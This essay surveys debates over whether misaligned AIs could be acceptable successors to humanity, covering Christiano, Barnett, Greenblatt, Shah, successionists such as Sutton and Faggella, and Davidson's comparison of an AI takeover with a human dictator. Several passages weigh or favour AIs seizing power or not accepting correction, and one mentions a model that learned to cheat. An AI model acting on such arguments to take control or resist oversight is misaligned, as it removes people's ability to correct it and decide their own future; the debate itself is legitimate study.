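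Christiano also warned against confusing an AI whose feelings matter with an AI whose goals are good. An automated PepsiCo might be conscious, and so wrong to torment, but still make terrible use of a galaxy. Companies may also train AIs to be so likeable that anyone who questions the automated PepsiCo's right to rule looks like a moral monster. He accepted that people could also make the opposite mistake and mistreat AIs that deserve sympathy.

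### Giving the world to strangers

Christiano didn't think every misaligned AI would be a bad successor. People help strangers who have nothing to offer in return, partly because they would want help if the positions were reversed. He found it plausible that this golden rule also covers aliens, and an AI with its own goals is something like an alien. If alignment turned out to be very hard, people might be able to keep control only by running a serious risk of extinction, and a "good cosmic citizen" might then let somebody else have the universe.

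To find a case where this would be reasonable, he imagined a bizarre way of building an AI. We would simulate the Earth until evolution produced an intelligent species, wait until its civilisation was almost as advanced as ours, then show it the real world and put it in charge. Its members would run on computers and perhaps think a thousand times faster than we do, so they could soon overtake us. They would be safer from ecological disaster than we are, and any AI they built would not think much faster than they did.

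If every civilisation in the universe did this, each would give up its own world and receive the world outside somebody else's simulation, and none would have to take the 10% risk of extinction. A selfish civilisation could cheat by accepting a new world without giving one up, so the simulators would test each civilisation and hand over their world only to those that would do the same for others. Even people who care only about themselves have some reason to cooperate, because they may be in a simulation and being tested.

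Christiano called the method "hideously intractable". Commenters doubted that anyone could predict what an alien society would do at the decisive moment, and one thought this might be as hard as alignment. Another said that a species kind enough to pass the test would already be aligned with us in the ordinary sense, though not by Christiano's definition, which requires following an operator's wishes. Christiano's example supports the modest conclusion that an AI needn't take orders from people to deserve their trust. We can learn less from it about the AIs that companies build, which learn from human writing but have no history like ours.

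### Barnett's case that alignment is neutral

Barnett went further in 2024. He considered total utilitarianism, which judges a world by adding up the wellbeing of everyone in it. Some versions count how happy conscious beings are, and others count how far beings get what they want. He argued roughly as follows:

1. Happiness and satisfied preferences count equally, whoever has them.
2. Misaligned AIs would probably be conscious.
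3. Reaching their goals could satisfy them, however odd the goals were.
4. People in control would not try very hard to fill the universe with happy beings.
5. So, as far as anyone can tell, a future under misaligned AIs would be about as good as one under aligned AIs.

To support the second premise, Barnett points to the octopus, which seems to be conscious even though its last common ancestor with people was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different animals, it is probably not a rare accident. Many theories also explain consciousness by the way a brain handles information, and a computer could handle information the same way. The octopus is weaker evidence about computers than about animals, because octopuses and people both think with nerve cells.

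On the third premise, Barnett compares the paperclip maximiser with a person who wants a luxury watch. He argues that wanting the watch is no nobler than wanting a paperclip, and that satisfying either desire could please somebody. He also doesn't expect AIs to have goals as odd as making paperclips, because they learn human ideas of what is valuable from their training data.

For the fourth, he notes that few people are total utilitarians. Most spend their money on themselves and their families. Apart from having children, people create conscious beings mainly to use them, as farmers raise animals for meat. People also like to keep nature wild, even where a utilitarian might prefer data centres full of happy minds. Aligned AIs might also make a few billion people extremely rich, while misaligned AIs might support a far larger population of AIs on modest incomes, which a total utilitarian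 could prefer.

Barnett still thinks alignment would clearly help people now alive, because AIs that shared their preferences would want to keep them alive and improve their lives. It would also help anyone who wants the human species to continue, though he considers that wish speciesist, meaning it favours a group just for its species. He thinks extinction would be terrible mainly because everyone alive would die. But he doesn't think it would be far worse than the same billions dying of old age over several decades.

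### On purpose or by accident

Greenblatt replied that Barnett focused too much on ordinary economic life. He expects an advanced civilisation to use only a tiny fraction of its computers to run the economy, and he thinks nearly all the value will come from people or AIs who set out to create good lives. Christiano had made a similar point to a commenter, saying that if an AI wants many copies of some object and the objects happen to be conscious, their lives probably won't add much value, because nobody is trying to make them good.

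Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a computer running minds designed to be happy produces 1,000 units of wellbeing and a computer doing ordinary work produces 1. If humans devote 5% of their computers to happy minds, the average is about 51 units per computer (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 1). If AIs devote none, the average is 1, and if they devote 10%, it is about 101. The result depends almost entirely on how much the beings in control care about creating good lives and whether they know how.

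Greenblatt expects humans to do better than misaligned AIs. Some very rich people already give away large parts of their wealth, and people may become wiser with much longer lives and better advice. Even if only a tenth of people cared about using computers for good, they might get most of the computing power at a low price, because the rest might compete for status by buying land on Earth or the prettiest stars instead. He also expects training to give AIs complicated values that are slightly off. Even if two groups both tried to create good experiences, those created by one group might be 100 times less valuable by the other's standards.

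Barnett answered that selfish happiness counts too, because an AI that makes itself intensely happy adds as much to the total as one that makes another AI equally happy out of kindness. He also asked why humans should be more likely than AIs to reflect and be generous. Greenblatt thought that purely selfish beings would usually create too few others to matter much, and that current training probably gives AIs preferences about results in the world rather than about their own experiences. If so, achieving their goals might not make them happy, though utilitarians who value satisfied preferences would still count it as good.

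The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in the same discussion, offered a simple model. Imagine a million possible sets of values that could come out of human moral ideas, and suppose humans hold 1,000 of them, including yours. If humans keep control and give each set equal weight, yours gets 1/1,000. A misaligned AI holds a random selection of S sets from the million. The chance that it includes yours is S/1,000,000, and yours would then get 1/S of the weight, so its average weight is

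S/1,000,000 × 1/S = 1/1,000,000

You would lose 99.9% of your influence on average. Barnett replied that human values also change from one generation to the next, and that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. Shah was somewhat worried about that, but he expects to have much more in common with future humans than with a misaligned AI.

The model treats the AI's values as random, but Barnett denies that they would be. If an AI learned exactly the 1,000 sets of values that humans hold, your values would lose no weight. Today's AI models have learned human moral ideas, but it is hard to know how far they would act on those ideas if nobody could correct them.

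In a later essay, Barnett argued that people who want to delay AI usually treat human extinction by AI like an asteroid strike, although an asteroid would leave no civilisation behind and AIs might build one. One reader objected that he had given no evidence that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as ours. He answered that it could be far better or far worse, and that people should suspend judgement until they know more. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments to see how arbitrary the preference for human values sounds. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims to be impartial, but it doesn't apply to people who openly want their own values to survive.

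### How much has to go right?

A universe full of conscious AIs might still lack most of the value it could have had. An AI that valued pleasure but not variety, for example, might fill a galaxy with copies of the same pleasant experience. Suppose a good future depends on five independent questions like this, and an AI has an even chance of getting each one right. If one wrong answer ruins everything, the future has only about a 3% chance of being good. If each right answer adds a fifth of the possible value, the future will have half of that value on average. The argument that a good future needs many things at once is therefore much stronger if a single mistake can ruin the rest.

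Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, gives an example of a mistake that could ruin nearly everything. Total utilitarians think any happy life makes the world better, while some philosophers think a new life does so only if its wellbeing is above a certain level. These views could disagree about whether to use the same resources to support a million people with a wellbeing of 100 each or a billion people with a wellbeing of 1.

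| View | A million people at 100 | A billion people at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Count all wellbeing | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Count only wellbeing above 10, and subtract any shortfall | 90 million | −9 billion |

Philosophers disagree about which worlds are good, and the best world on one view is a disaster on another. An AI that maximised the wrong total could create an enormous number of lives that it would have been better not to create.

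But people might get the answer wrong too. Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, guesses that a compromise between reasonable moral views would achieve less than 10% of the value of the best possible world. The blogger expects that under human control, nobody will still be steering the world toward any moral aim, and guesses that such a world would achieve less than 10% of the compromise's value. On these guesses, human control could lose more than 99% of the possible value even if nothing dramatic went wrong.

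The essay recommends giving AIs most important decisions, but only after strong evidence that they aren't scheming, a period of testing on smaller decisions, and proof that they change their minds in response to better moral arguments. A misaligned AI that seized power would have skipped these safeguards. The essay is therefore a better argument against complacency about human rule than for accepting rule by whichever AI takes over.

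### Workers who suffer

Conscious AIs could be miserable. One researcher who replied to Christiano worried about suffering on an astronomical scale. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do that. A superintelligence might build worker agents that feel pain if that made them more efficient. People evolved to have empathy for one another, but an AI without rivals might have no reason to have any for its workers. If very simple programs can suffer, the number of sufferers could be huge.

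Another commenter doubted that pain would be much use to clever minds, which can see that an action will harm them and avoid it without being in pain. The commenter thought fear and stress were more likely. AIs would probably spend much more time working than enjoying the results, so what work felt like could determine whether their lives were good. If an economy had a trillion conscious workers and 1% of them led miserable lives, 10 billion would be suffering, more than the number of people now alive.

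Human rule might not prevent large-scale suffering. People already keep billions of animals in factory farms, and could treat AI workers as badly if they doubted that the workers could suffer. An AI trained to care only about humans might be just as indifferent to other minds. Still, some people campaign against factory farming and sometimes win, whereas a world ruled by a single AI that gave no weight to suffering might have nobody able to object.

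### People who want AIs to take over

Successionists think it would be acceptable or good for AIs to replace humans as the beings who shape the future. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Richard Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, who calls succession to AI "inevitable" and says people shouldn't resist it, although the machines may "displace us from existence". But being inevitable wouldn't make succession good, just as doctors are right to postpone death even though everybody dies eventually. Even if something is bound to replace us, we have reason to care whether it will be a rich civilisation or an automated corporation.

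Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who researches the AI market, is more selective about what should replace us. He wants developers to build a "worthy successor" so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. He held a symposium on the idea, according to a 2025 WIRED report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes another of Faggella's symposiums, in New York in September 2025. He told the audience that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is only a torch carrying the flame. If AI could carry it further and have kinds of bliss that people can't imagine, he thought we should let it. The guests included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. A researcher at one of the major AI companies told the reporter that it would be fine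 if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

Vox concludes that the view is no longer fringe. An invitation-only event is poor evidence of how many people hold it, but some attendees work in places where they could act on it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also reports that such ideas are gaining momentum, and gives the extreme example of Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion that would worship an AI.

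Faggella's argument depends on the AIs being conscious and having good experiences. A model that has learned from human writing can describe bliss without feeling any, so the researcher's comfort about the human spirit doesn't show that AIs would have such experiences. Vox's reporter objects that value is always value to someone, and that people are valuable to themselves. Successionists can answer that AIs might be valuable to themselves too. But since the universe doesn't care who lives in it, her point still counts against asking people to step aside for its sake.

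Another critic attacked attempts to find a single quantity that a successor should increase. By one standard measure, the most complex thing possible is random noise. Maximising entropy, a measure of disorder, would produce a cloud of gas, and minimising it would freeze everything. The critic compared successionists to someone who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants that are greener than real ones. A commenter answered that a better forest needn't be plastic and might have trees the size of redwoods, fireflies, and no mosquitoes. The critic's argument works well against replacing people with whatever scores highest on some formula, but it doesn't rule out a successor that would be better by our own standards.

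Kulveit thinks successionism spreads partly because it makes the prospect of being replaced less painful. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he says it draws partly on the idea that humans are cruel, irrational apes whose loss would not be very tragic. This may explain why the view appeals to people who expect AI to replace them, but it doesn't show that the view is false.

Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the term "AI successionism" is too narrow. Many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by separate AIs but hope to merge with machines or upload their own minds, which might also end the biological species. Unlike successionists, however, someone who wants to live on as an upload needs an AI that serves them, so misalignment would ruin their plans.

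Elon Musk's position is unclear. In 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a speciesist for wanting to keep digital minds from taking over. In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one). *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took this as support for replacing humans, but the post doesn't say that people should disappear.

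### A human dictator or an AI?

People who would rather not hand control to AIs may still need to consider the alternative. Davidson, who researches AI software progress, compared an AI that seizes the world with a person who uses AI to do the same, and leaned toward preferring the AI. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness, and ordinary life still does, whereas developers mostly reward AIs for being kind, honest and helpful. Developers can also watch an AI far more closely than society can watch a person.

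But the AIs and people who would seize power are not average. Suppose we score the futures they would create from 0 to 100. Suppose also that of every 100 possible AIs, 90 would create a future that scores 80 and 10 would create one that scores 5, for an average of 72.5, while of every 100 people, 80 would create a future that scores 60 and 20 would create one that scores 30, for an average of 54. AIs do better on average, but if only the worst of each kind seize power, the AI's future scores 5 and the human's scores 30.

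Davidson answers that an AI might seize power because it hadn't learned to obey rules and accept correction, even if its other values were good. If half of the AIs that took over came from the better group, their futures would be worth 42.5 on average, again more than the human's 30. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how far an AI's obedience and its other values fail together. In the Anthropic experiment, learning to cheat also made a model cooperate with malicious people, which suggests that they can fail together, at least in some kinds of training.

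The people most likely to seize the world are also unlike the average person. Davidson expects them to be ruthless and self-obsessed, and some might be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. On the other hand, a dictator who already had everything would have less reason to mistreat anyone, and most people like happiness, friendship and games. But an AI would be more competent, and so less likely to wreck the future through a stupid mistake.

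He worries that future training will consist mostly of automated tasks that reward speed and progress but put little weight on kindness. An AI trained that way might fill the universe with well-organised projects of no value to anyone. He suggests training programming agents in simulated companies and sometimes grading how they treat their colleagues and customers.

Commenters were less hopeful. One objected that training by reward often produces goals the trainers didn't want. Another thought Davidson's view might have been right for models that learned mostly from human writing, but not for newer models, which are trained heavily on whether they get results. The comparison with a dictator also sets a low standard, because a future run by AI could be better than one run by a dictator and still much worse than one in which many people share power.

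### Choosing for people who object

Someone can believe that a universe of happy AIs would be better than a human one and still think it wrong to kill or overrule people to create it. Total utilitarianism doesn't, in principle, separate how good an outcome is from whether it is right to bring it about, but most other moral views do. One researcher told Vox that he didn't mind human extinction, but he was speaking for himself, and the reporter thinks the average person would find the idea repugnant.

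Barnett compares the replacement of people by AIs to the replacement of each generation by the next, since in both cases one group dies out and another, with somewhat different values, carries on. The comparison fits a gradual handover in which people live out their lives while AIs become more numerous, but not a takeover in which AIs kill people, because new generations don't usually kill the ones before them.

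Barnett also argues that people now alive might accept a considerable risk of extinction for their own sake. He cites a model by the economist Chad Jones in which people should accept up to a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for the growth that AI might bring, if each doubling of income is worth the same to them. If extra income matters less than that to people who are already rich, they should accept much less risk, unless AI also lets them live much longer. Whoever builds the AI makes this choice for everyone, though a 90-year-old might accept the risk and a healthy 20-year-old might refuse it.

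Bentham's Bulldog compares handing power to wise AIs to electing representatives, and suggests that humans could keep the resources near Earth while AIs used distant space for whatever is most valuable. People could vote for such an arrangement. Far fewer would have to give anything up than in a takeover, and anyone who cared only about life on Earth would lose little. But Teslo (2026) argues in *Handing over humanity* that even optimistic visions leave little room for people to determine their own lives. She quotes someone at a large AI lab who expects a permanent loss of human control and doesn't want it, but sees death as the only alternative.

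Christiano thought people should prefer aligned AI even if they knew how to build a misaligned one that would probably be a good successor, because they could always hand over control later. Suppose a human future is worth 100 and an AI future is equally likely to be worth 150 or 50, so that the two are equal on average, as Barnett's argument suggests. If people keep control until they learn which kind of AI they have, and hand over only to the better kind, they can expect 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 100 = 125. If they would keep control whatever they learned, they get 100, the same as they could expect from handing over at once.

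Barnett objects that this gives human judgement a special status. He adds that if we wait, people alive today will die before the choice is made, and a new generation with different values will make it. Greenblatt agrees that the option is valuable only if the people in control eventually choose well, but he expects that enough of them will.
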